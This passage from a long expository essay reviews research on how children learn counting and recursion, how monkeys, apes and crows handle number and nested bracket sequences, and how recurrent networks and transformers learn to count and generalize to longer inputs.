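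Fodor would say that a learner who can already express the recursive rule hasn't gained a new concept by choosing it. Piantadosi and colleagues reply that the learner combines old parts in a new way, and that this is the only novelty a theory of learning needs. Whether to call the result a new kind of concept is partly a matter of definition, but the dispute also involves the factual question of whether two-year-olds have a general ability to use a rule inside itself. The model assumes they do, so its success doesn't show that they have this ability.

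The model also differs from Carey's theory in a way researchers could test. In her theory, the child gets the idea from "one", "two" and "three" by analogy, so hearing larger numbers shouldn't be essential. In the model, a learner who only ever heard the first three words would never switch, because a table of three lines would account for everything the learner had heard. Researchers couldn't ethically keep large numbers from children, but they could give some three-knowers extra examples of them. Children who hear more talk about numbers tend to know more number words, even after researchers allow for differences in family background. This fits the model, although such children may differ in other ways too.

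### Counting correctly without knowing what comes next

If children learn to count by discovering that each number word means one more than the last, they should be able to use that fact even when they can't count the objects. Sarnecka and Carey tested this with 73 children aged two to four. In one task, an experimenter puts four toy frogs in a box, where the child can't see them, and says that there are four. The experimenter then adds another frog and asks whether there are now five or six. Only children who had mastered the cardinal principle understood that adding one object means moving exactly one word forward, which seemed to confirm Carey's account.

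But in *Does learning to count involve a semantic induction?*, Davidson, Eng and Barner (2012) tested 84 children who had all passed Wynn's task and found that many did not know that neighbouring words in their list differ by one. Many also couldn't say which of two numbers in the list was greater. According to Schneider, Pankonin and colleagues (2021), in *Starting small*, children at first learn the relation between neighbouring words piecemeal, so a child may know that one more than four is five without realising that adding one to any number gives the next number in the list. This would explain why Sarnecka and Carey found that some counters understood the relation while Davidson and colleagues found that many did not.

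*To infinity and beyond* (Cheung, Rubenson and Barner, 2017) reports that children extend the successor function to all possible numbers only years after they learn to count. If so, understanding the successor function can't be what makes them able to count. Carey seems to have moved toward this view. In 2019, she and Barner suggested that new counters may follow a "blind procedure", pointing to each object, saying the next word and giving the last one as the answer, and learn only later why this works.

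The finding also affects how we should read the computer model. A child who steps through the list while pointing at objects gives the same answers as one who has the recursive rule, so we can't tell which method a child uses from their success at handing over seven fish. Even a child who has the rule might fail the question about the frogs, because it requires working out what the rule implies about hidden objects, not just carrying it out on objects in view. Piantadosi and colleagues treat this reasoning about the rule as a further step beyond using it.

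Children do change suddenly at three and a half or four, when a child who could hand over only three objects becomes able to hand over nine. But the change looks more like learning to use a tool than grasping a theory of number. Two 2026 papers from Barner's laboratory, LADLab, also separate knowing a word from knowing how numbers are related. Yu, Thorne and Barner report in *Training "zero" in preschoolers* that children quickly learned what "zero" refers to but were slow to connect it with the other numbers. Maheshwari and Barner conclude in *One, Two, Three, Four… What's More?* that children use successor relations, not matches between words and estimates, to learn that later number words mean larger numbers.

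### Numbers that never end

A child who counts by a blind procedure has to stop when the words run out. Going further takes what Rips and colleagues call "advanced counting", the ability to produce the next number word from any starting point. This is easier because most number words follow a pattern. In English, 27 words are enough to count to 99: the 19 from "one" to "nineteen", and the eight tens from "twenty" to "ninety". Adding "hundred" takes the count to 999, and adding "thousand" takes it to 999,999. A child who knows the pattern can produce nearly a million numbers from 29 words, including many the child has never heard. Children who speak a language with a more regular pattern than English, such as Cantonese, often count higher at a younger age.

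By about five and a half, many American children judge that numbers never end and that it is always possible to add one, as Chu, Cheung and colleagues (2020) report in *Counting to Infinity*. The same children generally do well when someone adds an object to a set labelled "five" and asks for the new label. They come to judge that numbers never end about a year and a half to two years after most children learn to count out a set.

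A child may also hear adults say that "numbers go on and on" and misunderstand it. Piantadosi and colleagues retell a 1991 interview with a child who believed that numbers stop at "million and ninety-nine" and then go back to zero. The child had heard everybody say that numbers go on and on, and thought this meant you start again. When the interviewer suggested a million and one hundred, the child replied, "I wish there was a million and one hundred, but there isn't." This belief is close to Jan's system, which looked like a philosopher's invention. The child had many number words and a rule for producing them, but still lacked the idea that the next number is always new.

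Asking children for numbers they can't have memorised is therefore a stronger test than asking them about infinity. Sullivan, Cramer-Benjamin and colleagues (2023), in *Everything is Infinite*, gave children ordinary numbers as high as 271 and asked which number comes next. They also invented a language called Mobi and asked what comes after "Mobi-five". No child has heard anyone count in Mobi, so a child who answers "Mobi-six" must be extending a pattern from familiar numbers to new ones.

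## Number and nested sequences in monkeys, apes and crows

In *The Descent of Man* (1871), Charles Darwin argued that the minds of people and the higher animals differ in degree and not in kind. Number is a good test of this because children learn the first three or four number words slowly, then quickly master the rest of their counting list. If Darwin was right, an animal with enough training might show some sign of the same change.

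Tetsuro Matsuzawa and his colleagues at Kyoto University taught a chimpanzee named Ai to pick the numeral that matched a number of objects, and she eventually learned the numerals up to nine. Marc Hauser, Noam Chomsky and Tecumseh Fitch pointed out in 2002 that chimpanzees, unlike children, took about as long to learn each new numeral as the one before. This resembles filling in a table, where each new entry takes as much work as the last.

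Ai's training also differed from a child's. Children memorise the list of number words first and, in Carey's theory, use its order to work out what the later words mean. Ai first learned numerals as labels for quantities and later learned to put them in order. So we can't infer from Ai's steady pace how a chimpanzee would learn if it knew the list first.

Crows can also produce a set number of calls. In 2024, Diana Liao, Andreas Nieder and their colleagues at the University of Tübingen reported that they had trained crows to give one to four calls in response to signals that stood for those numbers. The sound of the first call predicted how many would follow, so the crows seem to have planned the total before they started. This is impressive control, but four pairs of signals and responses are few enough to memorize, and people don't need to count when there are only one to four items.

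### Brackets inside brackets

The counting rule uses recursion, and some researchers have looked for recursion in animals without involving number. They use centre-embedded sequences, in which one matched pair sits inside another, as in ( [ ] ). The sentence "The cat the dog chased ran" has this form, because "the dog chased" sits inside "the cat ran". The same brackets can also form a crossed sequence, ( [ ) ], or stand side by side, ( ) [ ].

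Nesting requires an animal to connect things that are not next to each other. Monkeys and apes can do that, and TheScienceBreaker dates the ability to at least 50 million years ago, when they last shared a common ancestor with people. It is harder to establish whether they can also nest one pair inside another.

In 2004, Fitch and Hauser reported that people could learn to recognise strings such as AABB and AAABBB, while cotton-top tamarins could not. Perruchet and Rey (2005), in *Does the mastery of center-embedded linguistic structures distinguish humans from nonhuman primates?*, questioned whether this experiment tested centre-embedding. The strings don't pair particular As with particular Bs, so a listener can succeed by counting the As and the Bs. When later experimenters paired each A with a specific B, people failed to notice pairs that closed in the wrong order, which suggests that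 they had been counting or using a similar shortcut.

Ferrigno, Cheyette and colleagues (2020), in *Recursive sequence generation in monkeys, children, U.S. adults, and native Amazonians*, avoided this problem by using brackets, which come in pairs. They showed participants four brackets at random positions and trained them to touch the brackets in the order { ( ) }, and then trained them on { [ ] }. A participant could memorise these as two arbitrary lists. The researchers then tested participants with the two inner pairs, ( ) and [ ], which they had never seen together, and rewarded any order.

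Four brackets have 24 possible orders, and two of them are centre-embedded, so random touching would produce one about 8% of the time. A participant who had learned only that opening brackets come early and closing brackets late would produce centre-embedded and crossed sequences equally often.

Ten US adults, 50 US children aged three to five, 37 Tsimane' adults and three rhesus macaques took part. The researchers excluded 15 children and 16 Tsimane' adults who didn't learn the training lists. Two years later, Liao, Brecht and colleagues gave the same test to two carrion crows (*Recursive sequence generation in crows*, 2022).

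| Group | Nested answers | Crossed answers |
|---|---|---|
| US adults | 93% | about 4% or less |
| Tsimane' adults | 63% | 22% |
| US children | 43% | 17% |
| Crows | 38% | 18% |
| Monkeys, first test | 26% | 28% |
| Monkeys, after two more training lists | 25% | 10% |

People in all three groups preferred nested sequences to crossed ones, and so did the crows. At first the monkeys produced both equally often, as if they were relying on each bracket's usual place in the list. After more training, they crossed the brackets less often but didn't nest them more often. One monkey, Coltrane, had begun to put the pairs side by side. The other two, Horatio and Beyoncé, nested the brackets in 48 of 150 trials and crossed them in 15.

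### Habits that produce nesting

An animal can produce a nested sequence without having a rule for nesting. *Centre-embedded structures are a by-product of associative learning and working memory constraints* (Rey, Perruchet and Fagot, 2012) reports that baboons trained intensively on pairs of shapes spontaneously ordered their responses in a centre-embedded way. *What baboons can (not) tell us about natural language grammars* (Poletiek, Fitz and Bocanegra, 2016) replies that the baboons had learned which response went with each shape and, after seeing two shapes in a row, responded to the more recent one first. Responding in this way produces the order A₁ A₂ B₂ B₁ and shows little about grammar.

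A similar habit would solve the bracket test. In training, "(" always came just before ")", and "[" just before "]". Suppose a monkey has also learned that opening brackets come early. In the test it touches "(", then "[", and then "]", because "]" has always followed "[". Only ")" is left, so the result is ( [ ] ).

Ferrigno and colleagues tried to rule this out by testing the three monkeys with brackets they had never seen. On the first five trials with each new list, when any order earned a reward, the monkeys produced 135 nested sequences and 109 crossed ones. If both kinds were equally likely, a split at least that uneven would occur about 11% of the time, so this is weak evidence. The monkey Beyoncé did best, with 34 nested sequences out of 50. A single monkey would produce a split at least that uneven by chance less than 2% of the time, but at least one of three monkeys would do so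 about 5% of the time.

Tests with new brackets also don't rule out a simpler strategy. The two brackets of a pair match in shape and colour, and the researchers drew a border around each closing bracket. Arnaud Rey told Scientific American that this border could have taught the crows which brackets to leave until later. With any two pairs, old or new, an animal could touch the two brackets without borders, then the partner of the one it had just touched, and then the remaining bracket.

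Liao and colleagues made the task harder by giving the crows three pairs of brackets. Six brackets have 720 possible orders, only six of which are fully nested, so the chance of producing one at random is below 1%. The crows nested the brackets in 579 of 1,343 answers (43%). In some tests, each pair kept its position from training, so the crows could have relied on remembered positions. In the others, two pairs had occupied the same position in training, so remembered positions gave conflicting answers, and the crows nested the brackets in 31% of their answers.

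That is much better than chance, and better than the 17% they would get by touching all the opening brackets first and the closing ones in any order. But closing the most recently opened bracket first and then guessing the order of the other two would give 50%, and a crow that did this would swap the last two brackets half the time. More than half of the crows' answers fitted none of the patterns that Liao and colleagues describe. If swaps of the last two brackets are common among those answers, the crows may have been guessing at the end, but if they are rare, the crows probably remembered the order of all three opening brackets.

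Neither study tested animals on deeper nesting than they had seen in training. Liao and colleagues decided against it because even children struggle with deeper nesting than they have been taught, and they compare the problem to number words, which children learn one at a time before they can use the whole list. That is a reasonable argument for not testing the crows this way, but deeper nesting is the best test of whether an animal has learned a rule or only a set of cases.

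### How much nesting people can follow

People can't handle much nesting either. In English, one clause inside another is easy enough to follow, but hardly anyone can follow "The senator the chef the mouse saw attacked laughed", which has two nested clauses. *Under What Conditions Can Recursion Be Learned?* reports that each phrase added at the end, as in "the dog on the sidewalk near the tree by the house", makes a sentence only slightly harder to understand, while adding clauses in the middle makes it a good deal harder.

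Computer scientists usually describe nesting with a stack, a memory in which the last item to go in is the first to come out. Someone who puts in A, B and C gets back C, B and A, which is the order needed to close three brackets. A queue returns A first. To reverse the list with a queue, a person has to run through it from the beginning to find C, again to find B, and again to find A. Reversing four items this way takes 4 + 3 + 2 + 1 = 10 steps, compared with four to repeat them in their original order.

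To find out which of these mechanisms people use, Ferrigno, Cheyette and Carey (2025), in *Do Humans Use Push‐Down Stacks When Learning or Producing Center‐Embedded Sequences?*, trained 100 adults on sequences of two pairs, half of them on nested sequences and half on crossed ones, then tested them on sequences of up to four pairs. Participants found crossed sequences easier to learn and produce, whereas a stack should have made nested ones easier. The times between their responses also fitted a search through a queue. Similarly, German nests certain verbs where Dutch crosses them, and in an earlier experiment Dutch speakers found the crossed order easier to understand than German speakers found the nested one.

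So when people nest shapes, they seem to repeatedly search an ordinary memory for lists, which monkeys also have. This makes a special human mechanism for nesting less likely, at least in tasks of this kind. It doesn't rule one out for language, where a nested clause also changes the meaning of the sentence around it. In "The cat the dog chased ran," the clause "the dog chased" identifies which cat ran, whereas an inner bracket gives no information about an outer one.

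### More capacity and no new mechanism

Cantlon and Piantadosi (2024), in *Uniquely human intelligence arose from expanded information capacity*, argue that human intelligence comes from a general increase in information capacity, meaning how much information per unit of time a mind can store and pass between its parts. A species with more capacity can learn rules that a species with less cannot represent at all. Cantlon told Carnegie Mellon University that Darwin was right that humans and other animals differ in degree, but that differences in degree lead to differences in kind.

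Cantlon and Piantadosi make three predictions:

- Other species will have some success on every test of a supposedly unique human ability.
- Species will differ measurably on basic tasks of learning and memory.
- Small increases in capacity will sometimes produce large changes in what a mind can do.

There is good evidence for partial success. In one study, researchers compared a young bonobo with a child who had had similar experience of language. The bonobo could tell "Put some water in the coke" from "Put some coke in the water", so he used the order of the words. He had trouble with requests like "Give the peas and the sweet potatoes to Kelly". Cantlon and Piantadosi attribute this to the demand on his memory, since he had to keep two foods in mind. They may be right, but his trouble also fits another theory. Some linguists think the special human ability is joining two things into a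 new unit, such as "the peas and the sweet potatoes".

People and other animals differ greatly on basic tasks. When animals had to find the odd one out of three wooden objects, chimpanzees took 2,208 trials to reach 90% accuracy and monkeys took 3,508. Children aged three to five took about 200. Memory for a list of items fades about three times faster in monkeys than in people, and about three times faster in pigeons than in monkeys. Evolution is unlikely to have prepared children specially for wooden objects, so Cantlon and Piantadosi attribute the children's speed to a general advantage in learning. But children might also learn faster by forming the rule "pick the odd one", as we would expect if people had a special ability to form rules.

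The bracket experiments give the capacity theory mixed support. Among 25 of the children, those who could repeat longer lists of digits nested more often, though the relation was modest. Ferrigno and colleagues estimated how often participants touched a bracket by mistake, and calculated that without these slips, the monkeys would have nested 38% of the time instead of 26%, and the gap between them and the children would have shrunk from 17 percentage points to 10. But slips have many causes besides poor memory, and most of the gap would remain. The monkeys were also more accurate than the children on the training lists during the test (68% against 60%), yet at first only the children carried the pattern over to new combinations.

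### Why four items might matter

Cantlon and Piantadosi's main argument for a jump in ability uses the sequence ABAB. The pair AB doesn't repeat until the fourth item, so a learner that can hold only three items at a time can memorise what it sees but can't notice the repetition or find the rule.

We can compare the length of a rule with the length of the sequence it replaces, counting each symbol equally. "Repeat AB twice" uses four symbols (repeat, A, B and 2), and so does ABAB, so the rule saves nothing. "Repeat AB three times" also uses four, while ABABAB uses six. Cantlon and Piantadosi made this comparison by computer for every possible sequence, using programs built from operations such as repeating, pairing, reversing and recursion. For very short sequences, they generally found no program shorter than the sequence. Shorter programs began to appear once the learner could remember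 more than four or five items.

They connect this to children, who they think become able to combine four items in a rule between the ages of three and five, when children also learn to count out large sets. They think the successor function can only be learned from at least four items. The timing fits, but it is not very certain, because another estimate they cite puts the ability to handle relations among four things at age 11.

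The argument has two difficulties. First, an animal can produce ABAB by learning that B follows A and A follows B, which requires keeping track of only two items at a time and doesn't require noticing any repetition. Second, chimpanzees seem to have enough memory to pass the threshold. After a year of practice at touching briefly flashed numerals in order, they did about as well as people when there were five numerals, and scored 65% with six, compared with 80% for people. Cantlon and Piantadosi reply that chimpanzees usually do much worse than people. When finding matching cards, for instance, chimpanzees can keep track of fewer than four, while people can keep track of more than 12.

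The computer comparison also assumes that the learner already has operations such as repetition and recursion. It shows that these operations are useless without enough memory, but not that a monkey has them and lacks only the memory. The computer model of children's counting had the same limitation, since its learner could express the recursive rule from the start.

Cantlon and Piantadosi also rely on a theorem about computers. A computer can check some patterns with a fixed amount of memory, however long they are. To check ABABAB and so on, it has to remember only the last letter. To check that a string of As is followed by an equally long string of Bs, it has to keep a count, which takes about 10 bits for a thousand As and 20 bits for a million. According to the theorem, if a computer's memory grows more slowly than log(log *n*) as the length *n* of the input increases, it can recognise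 only patterns that need a fixed amount of memory. More memory can therefore let a computer solve a new class of problems.

The theorem is about how memory grows as inputs get longer without limit, but a brain doesn't grow with its input. Macaques and people each have a fixed amount of memory in their brains, so both belong to the same class under the theorem unless they can store information somewhere else, such as on paper. A larger memory does help with inputs of limited length, and the human brain may well be able to check patterns that are too long for a macaque's, but that advantage is one of scale, like the higher count an odometer can reach with an extra wheel.

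### From ape to human

The capacity theory has a plausible biological basis. Most regions of the cortex are larger in humans than in other primates, and no one has found a type of neural circuit unique to people that handles grammar or logic. Human embryos produce cortical neurons for longer than those of other primates, which is a simple way for greater capacity to evolve. Crows have about as many neurons for their brain size as monkeys and do about as well on many tasks, despite having no layered cortex like ours. If crows really can handle nested sequences, the ability can't depend on a layered cortex.

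Alexander has used the step from ape to human to argue that scaling up a model might be enough, and Cantlon and Piantadosi draw a similar parallel with neural networks. They note that some networks score above the minimum on certain tasks only when they have billions of parameters, but acknowledge that researchers dispute the effect of size. Evolution doesn't isolate the effect of size either, because our ancestors' childhoods, social lives and ways of communicating changed over the same millions of years in which their brains grew.

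More capacity may explain why a person can learn to count when a chimpanzee apparently can't, but it doesn't give a person the count list, as the Pirahã show. Cantlon and Piantadosi agree that people have to learn most of what makes them unusual, and they think language increases capacity further by letting a single word stand for a complicated idea.

### The case for a missing ingredient

Hauser, Chomsky and Fitch proposed in 2002 that recursion is the core of the human language faculty and distinguishes it from animal communication. If they are right, more memory would let a monkey learn longer lists but would never give it the recursive rule. Cantlon and Piantadosi object that people can follow only about two levels of nesting and that some languages may not put sentences inside sentences. This doesn't refute the proposal, because a person can have a rule but lack the memory to apply it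 to deeper nesting, as Fodor and Pylyshyn argued about difficult sentences.

In *Darwin's Mistake* (2008), Derek Penn, Keith Holyoak and Daniel Povinelli chose a different ability, reasoning about relations between relations. Seeing that a dog is to a doghouse as a bird is to a birdhouse requires comparing two relations, not just the things themselves. Apes and young children often fail at such problems, but chimpanzees succeed more easily after learning tokens for "same" and "different". Crows and monkeys can solve simple versions without tokens.

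These successes show that the ability comes in degrees. The tokens make the problem easier, because a chimpanzee that labels each of two pairs "same" only has to compare two identical tokens. Number words help people in the same way, by replacing something hard to keep in mind with something easy to handle. However, the chimpanzees needed people to give them the tokens, whereas people invented their own.

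Stanislas Dehaene thinks the difference lies in how people represent what they learn. In a chapter on what makes humans singular, he proposes that separate circuits in the human brain for language, mathematics and music have become attuned to nested structures. In *Symbols and mental programs* (2022), he and his colleagues developed the idea that people store information as short programs made of symbols.

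In *The language of geometry*, adults, preschoolers and Mundurukú adults watched a series of positions on an octagon and had to predict the next ones. All three groups used symmetry and rotation, and readily combined them into larger nested rules. Their errors suggest they stored the shortest description of the sequence. Cantlon and Piantadosi also think people look for short programs, but they disagree with Dehaene about whether other primates lack the same basic operations or have them but too little memory to use them.

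### Findings that would separate the accounts

An experiment could give monkeys and crows the memory they may lack. A screen would show the opening brackets in the order the animal touched them, and remove each one when the animal closed it. The animal would then only have to close the last bracket still showing. Researchers could train it on two and three pairs, then test it on four or five without rewarding particular orders. Success would favour the capacity theory, because the screen would have added memory without supplying new answers, as blank paper does for a person. If the animal failed even though it could see everything it needed, it would probably be missing the rule.

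A habit of always closing the latest bracket is enough to produce nesting to any depth, if the animal also keeps a record of which brackets are still open. A defender of Hauser, Chomsky and Fitch might still call this only a habit, but the remaining disagreement would be about whether the animal treats an inner pair as a unit. Researchers could test this by teaching the animal to put a new kind of item inside a pair, then seeing whether it will put a whole nested sequence in the same place. Carnegie Mellon University reports that the team that ran the 2020 experiment expected that more complex tasks might give different results.

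Comparing monkeys with children whose memory is equally limited would also help. The capacity theory predicts that the two will find nesting about equally easy, while the other theories predict that children will still find it easier. Researchers would need to measure capacity separately from the abilities it is meant to explain, or they could attribute any failure to low capacity. Cantlon and Piantadosi acknowledge that capacity is hard to measure directly, partly because it may vary between tasks.

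Researchers could teach a chimpanzee an ordered list of numerals before teaching it what any of them mean. If it then learned "one", "two" and "three" slowly and the later numerals faster, the steady pace at which the chimpanzee Ai learned would look like a result of her training. If every numeral still took as long as the last, even with the list in view, the chimpanzee would be memorizing each numeral's meaning separately, whereas a child infers a rule.

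## Neural networks trained to count symbols

Researchers can choose every training example for a small artificial network and change its size, memory or design separately. They can't choose everything a monkey learns before an experiment or give it a larger memory.

In the standard test, a network has to accept strings with some number of *a*s followed by the same number of *b*s, such as ab or aaabbb, and reject strings like aabbb. Researchers train the network on short strings, then test it on strings longer than any in training. Success on the longer strings is called length generalization. *On Evaluating the Generalization of LSTM Models in Formal Languages* (2018) describes early experiments of this kind, some of which added a third letter, as in aabbcc.

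Suppose a network has only 100 possible internal states. After it reads the *a*s, its state is its only record of how many there were. If a string can begin with any number of *a*s from 1 to 101, at least two of these numbers, perhaps 40 and 97, must leave the network in the same state. If it then accepts 97 *b*s after 97 *a*s, it also wrongly accepts 97 *b*s after 40 *a*s. Every real network has a finite number of states, so, like any other physical counter, it fails at some length.

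### A running count

A recurrent network reads one symbol at a time. After each symbol it updates a list of numbers, called its state, using the same weights every time. Weiss, Goldberg and Yahav (2018), in *On the Practical Computational Power of Finite Precision RNNs for Language Recognition*, compared two popular designs, the LSTM (long short-term memory) and the GRU (gated recurrent unit). An LSTM updates each number *c* in its memory like this:

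new *c* = *f* × old *c* + *i* × *u*

Here *f* and *i* lie between 0 and 1, and *u* lies between −1 and 1. All three depend on the symbol and the current state. If training pushes *f* and *i* to 1, and makes *u* equal to +1 for each *a* and −1 for each *b*, then *c* is a running count. For aaabbb, *c* takes the values 1, 2, 3, 2, 1, 0, and the final 0 means the string has as many *a*s as *b*s.

The GRU's update looks similar:

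new *h* = *z* × old *h* + (1 − *z*) × *u*

In a GRU, the new value of *h* is a weighted average of the old value and a number between −1 and 1, so *h* can never leave that range. The GRU can count within the range by changing *h* in small steps, but only up to some limit.

Weiss and colleagues trained a ten-unit LSTM and a ten-unit GRU on strings with up to 100 each of *a* and *b*. The LSTM was still correct at 256 of each letter, but beyond that it began to reject matching strings and accept those with one *b* too many. Its *f* and *i* gates had not quite reached 1, so the amount it added for each *a* could differ slightly from the amount it subtracted for each *b*. A difference of 0.002 per pair would add up to about half a step after 256 pairs. The GRU made the same mistake from 39 *a*s onwards, well inside its training range.

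The two networks had the same number of units and the same task, so their different results came from their designs. The LSTM's mistake also looks like an error in carrying out a rule. It answered wrongly when given 1,000 *a*s and 1,000 *b*s, but one number in its memory still rose and then fell steadily, so it had learned to count, though slightly inaccurately.

### Attention takes an average

Transformers, the design behind most language models, have a fixed number of layers, and each layer works on every position in a string at once instead of stepping through them in order. Within a layer, a mechanism called attention lets one position collect information from the others. It takes a weighted average of what the positions contain, with weights that add up to 1.

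An average doesn't reveal how many things went into it. The average of three identical *a*s is the same as the average of thirty. A special marker at the start of the string gets round this problem. If attention spreads evenly over *n* items and the marker, the marker receives 1/(*n* + 1) of it, which is a quarter for three items and 1/31 for thirty. Later parts of the network could in principle work out *n* from that share, but neighbouring numbers soon become hard to tell apart:

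| Items | Marker's share | Drop when one more item is added |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.0909 | 0.0076 |
| 100 | 0.0099 | 0.0001 |
| 1,000 | 0.0010 | 0.000001 |
| 10,000 | 0.0001 | 0.00000001 |

With ten times as many items, the gap shrinks about a hundredfold.

Greater numerical precision helps networks count higher. A common 16-bit format keeps 11 significant binary digits, enough to store different shares for neighbouring numbers up to about 1,400. The 32-bit format keeps 24 digits, which raises the limit to about 12 million. Rounding during the calculation would lower both limits. Each extra binary digit doubles the range, so this limit is a matter of scale.

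But precision only keeps the shares distinct. The network still has to convert a share into a number.

### What larger weights can do

Larger weights can magnify the gaps, but no single multiplier suits all of them. Multiplying every share by a million would turn the gap between the shares for 1,000 and 1,001 into about 1, and the gap between those for 10 and 11 into about 7,600.

The network can make the gaps more even by giving the marker much more attention than the items. If the marker gets *g* times as much as each item, the items together receive *n*/(*n* + *g*). While *n* is tiny compared with *g*, this share rises in almost equal steps of 1/*g*, so multiplying it by *g* gives a good estimate:

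estimate = *gn* / (*n* + *g*)

Suppose *g* is 20,000. For 100 items the estimate is 99.502, which rounds correctly to 100. For 101 items it is 100.49, which also rounds to 100, so the network is off by one. For 200 items it would answer 198, and for 1,000 it would answer 952. To count correctly up to 1,000, ten times as far, it would need a *g* of about two million, which is a hundred times larger.

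In *Counting with Attention and LayerNorm*, Shaffy, Dhakal and colleagues (2026) proved that no choice of weights lets a network of this kind avoid the problem. They studied a transformer with a single attention layer and almost nothing else, which counts the spaces in a text of up to *L* characters and rounds its estimate to the nearest whole number. With ordinary attention, no finite weights make the estimate exactly right before rounding. Rounding can correct it for every text up to length *L*, but only if the weights grow with *L*. The magnification has to grow as *L*², but it is the product of two sets of weights, so each set only has to grow in proportion to *L*.

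Most transformers also rescale their internal numbers to a standard size, and Shaffy and colleagues found that the effect depends on where this happens. If the network rescales after attention and learns how much to stretch the result, a tenfold increase in range requires weights about 5.6 times as large. Without learned stretching, the weights must be about 32 times as large. If the network rescales before attention without learned stretching, there is a limit to how high it can count, whatever its weights, though the limit is higher for networks with more numbers at each position.

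Two changes to the design avoid growing weights. The first lets attention add up its inputs instead of averaging them. Every space then adds the same amount, as in the LSTM, and one fixed set of weights can count to any length if the arithmetic is exact. The second gives each possible answer its own output and chooses the one with the highest score. The weights stay small, but each number needs its own set, and the top two scores become harder to tell apart as texts get longer. In trained networks, the smallest gap between them fell from about 0.001 for texts of up to 100 characters to 0.000001 for texts of up to 1,000. The second design is similar to the table of strokes, because it has no entry for a number beyond its last output.

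Shaffy and colleagues suggest that trained transformers may fail on longer inputs because training stops when the weights are large enough for the training examples, and longer inputs need larger ones. They call this a hypothesis for full-sized models, which have many layers and other parts that might help.

### What a transformer can express

Many counting tasks don't require the number itself. To check whether a string of any length has more *a*s than *b*s, a network only has to compare the two letters' shares of the string. In *The Counting Power of Transformers*, Sälzer, Köcher and colleagues (2025) proved that a transformer can use comparisons to check any combination of polynomial inequalities between counts, such as whether the square of the number of *a*s is at least the number of *b*s, even without information about the order of the symbols.

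Their proof shows how to multiply by averaging. Take aaabb followed by an end marker, which makes six positions.

1. The network averages over all six positions to find the *a*s' share, 3/6.
2. It puts 3/6 at each *b* and 0 everywhere else.
3. It averages again and gets (2 × 3/6) / 6, or 6/36.

The numerator of 6/36 is three *a*s times two *b*s. The network can likewise compute 9/36 for the square of the number of *a*s, and 2/36 for the number of *b*s times the single marker. The denominators match, so it only has to check whether 9/36 is larger than 2/36. The same weights work for strings of any length, as long as the precision grows with the logarithm of the length.

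That proof shows only that suitable weights exist. To test whether training produces such weights, Sälzer and colleagues trained small transformers on half a million strings of up to 500 letters. The networks had to decide whether the number of *b*s was at most the number of *a*s raised to some power from 1 to 5. They were right at least 99% of the time on new strings of the lengths used in training, and 94% to 97% of the time on strings of 501 to 1,000 letters. Guessing would score 50%, so the networks had learned something that also works on longer strings. An exact rule would have scored 100%, however.

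Parity, the question of whether a string has an even number of *a*s, shows that a network able to express a task may still be hard to train on it. A recurrent network can solve parity with two states by switching between them at every *a*. Sälzer and colleagues proved that averaging transformers can't express parity without information about order. Transformers with that information can, and David Chiang and Peter Cholak worked out weights by hand that give the right answer at every length. But experiments have repeatedly found that transformers are hard to train on parity, although they easily learn which letter is more common.

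Shaffy and colleagues found a similar gap. Within a fixed limit on the size of the weights, they could write down weights that let one network design count correctly past 86,000. When they trained the same design under that limit, it counted correctly no further than 10,000.

### What training finds

In *Language Models Need Inductive Biases to Count Inductively*, Chang and Bisk (2024) trained several network designs to give the running count after each symbol. The networks saw up to 50 symbols in training and were tested on counts from 51 to 100. A network that has never produced "73" can't be expected to start doing so, so Chang and Bisk had to teach the number words above 50 without showing larger sets.

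Researchers first added the list of numbers from 1 to 100 to the training data. The transformers learned to recite it perfectly but still got every count above 50 wrong, much as a small child can recite numbers without being able to hand over that many toys. In another task, the networks were trained to count one symbol up to 100 and a different symbol only up to 50. After this training, some of the transformers could count the second symbol up to 100 too.

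In a harder task, each string began with a number and the network had to count on from it. For example, 45 followed by three symbols should give 46, 47 and 48. The training strings covered every number up to 100 but never had more than 50 symbols in a row. Chang and Bisk also tested two other tasks, a count that restarts after every ten symbols and separate counts for ten different symbols. The table shows the percentage of correct answers beyond the training length for four-layer networks, from the best of five training runs.

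| Design | Continue from a given number | Start again after ten | Separate counts |
|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Simple recurrent network | 100 | 100 | 85 |
| S4 | 100 | 100 | 73 |
| Mamba | 98 | 17 | 97 |
| RWKV | 94 | 13 | 100 |
| Transformer, rotary positions | 99 | 12 | 53 |
| Transformer, wave-based positions | 49 | 100 | 100 |
| Transformer, learned positions | 52 | 100 | 100 |
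| Transformer, one number per position | 84 | 12 | 98 |
| Transformer, no positions | 46 | 12 | 100 |

The transformers differed in how they received information about each symbol's position. None did well on all three tasks, and a method that helped with one often hurt performance on another. S4, Mamba and RWKV are newer recurrent designs that can process a whole string in parallel during training. Chang and Bisk suspect that these designs gain this ability by using simpler updates to their state, which make some kinds of counting harder.

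Adding layers didn't reliably help. On the task of continuing from a given number, the transformer with rotary positions improved from 38% with one layer to 93% with two and 99% with four, but the one with wave-based positions rose from 4% to 79% and then fell to 49%. Even the rotary version failed when the test strings were four times as long as those in training. The table gives the best of five runs, and for several designs a typical run did much worse.

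The recurrent networks' perfect scores on that task are also weaker evidence than they seem. A network can solve it by storing the current number and moving to the next one at each symbol. Training covers every such step between 1 and 100, so the test requires more steps in a row but no new ones. That would explain why the simple recurrent network succeeded although its state values, like the GRU's, stay between −1 and 1. It needs only a memorised list and a way to step through it, as in the blind procedure that Carey and Barner think children use. The result doesn't show what the network would do past 100.

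### How long the training strings must be

Like Fran's and Jan's number systems, two rules can agree on every short string and disagree on longer ones. One rule might accept a string only if it has equal numbers of each symbol, while the other also accepts any string with more than 10,000 *a*s.

*Quantitative Bounds for Length Generalization in Transformers* (Izzo, Nichani and Lee, 2025) calculates how long the training strings must be to guarantee that idealized transformers with one or two layers generalize to longer strings. It proves that two such networks that agree on every string up to a certain length also nearly agree on all longer ones. This is because attention depends on the proportions of symbols in a string. For any long string there is a shorter one with nearly the same proportions, so the network's behaviour on the short string predicts its behaviour on the long one.

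The required length grows with the size of the weights and the number of different symbols, and it grows as the permitted error shrinks. In one bound, halving the permitted error can quadruple the required length. Exact counting requires both large weights and a small error, because a difference of one item in a thousand changes the answer.

With more layers, a general guarantee is much harder to get. In *Length Generalization Bounds for Transformers*, Yang, Bergsträßer and colleagues (2026) represent transformers as short programs that count symbols and compare the counts. Only finitely many programs have a given size, so some training length must be enough to tell them all apart. But for programs that correspond to two or more layers, they prove that no algorithm can calculate such a length from the program's size.

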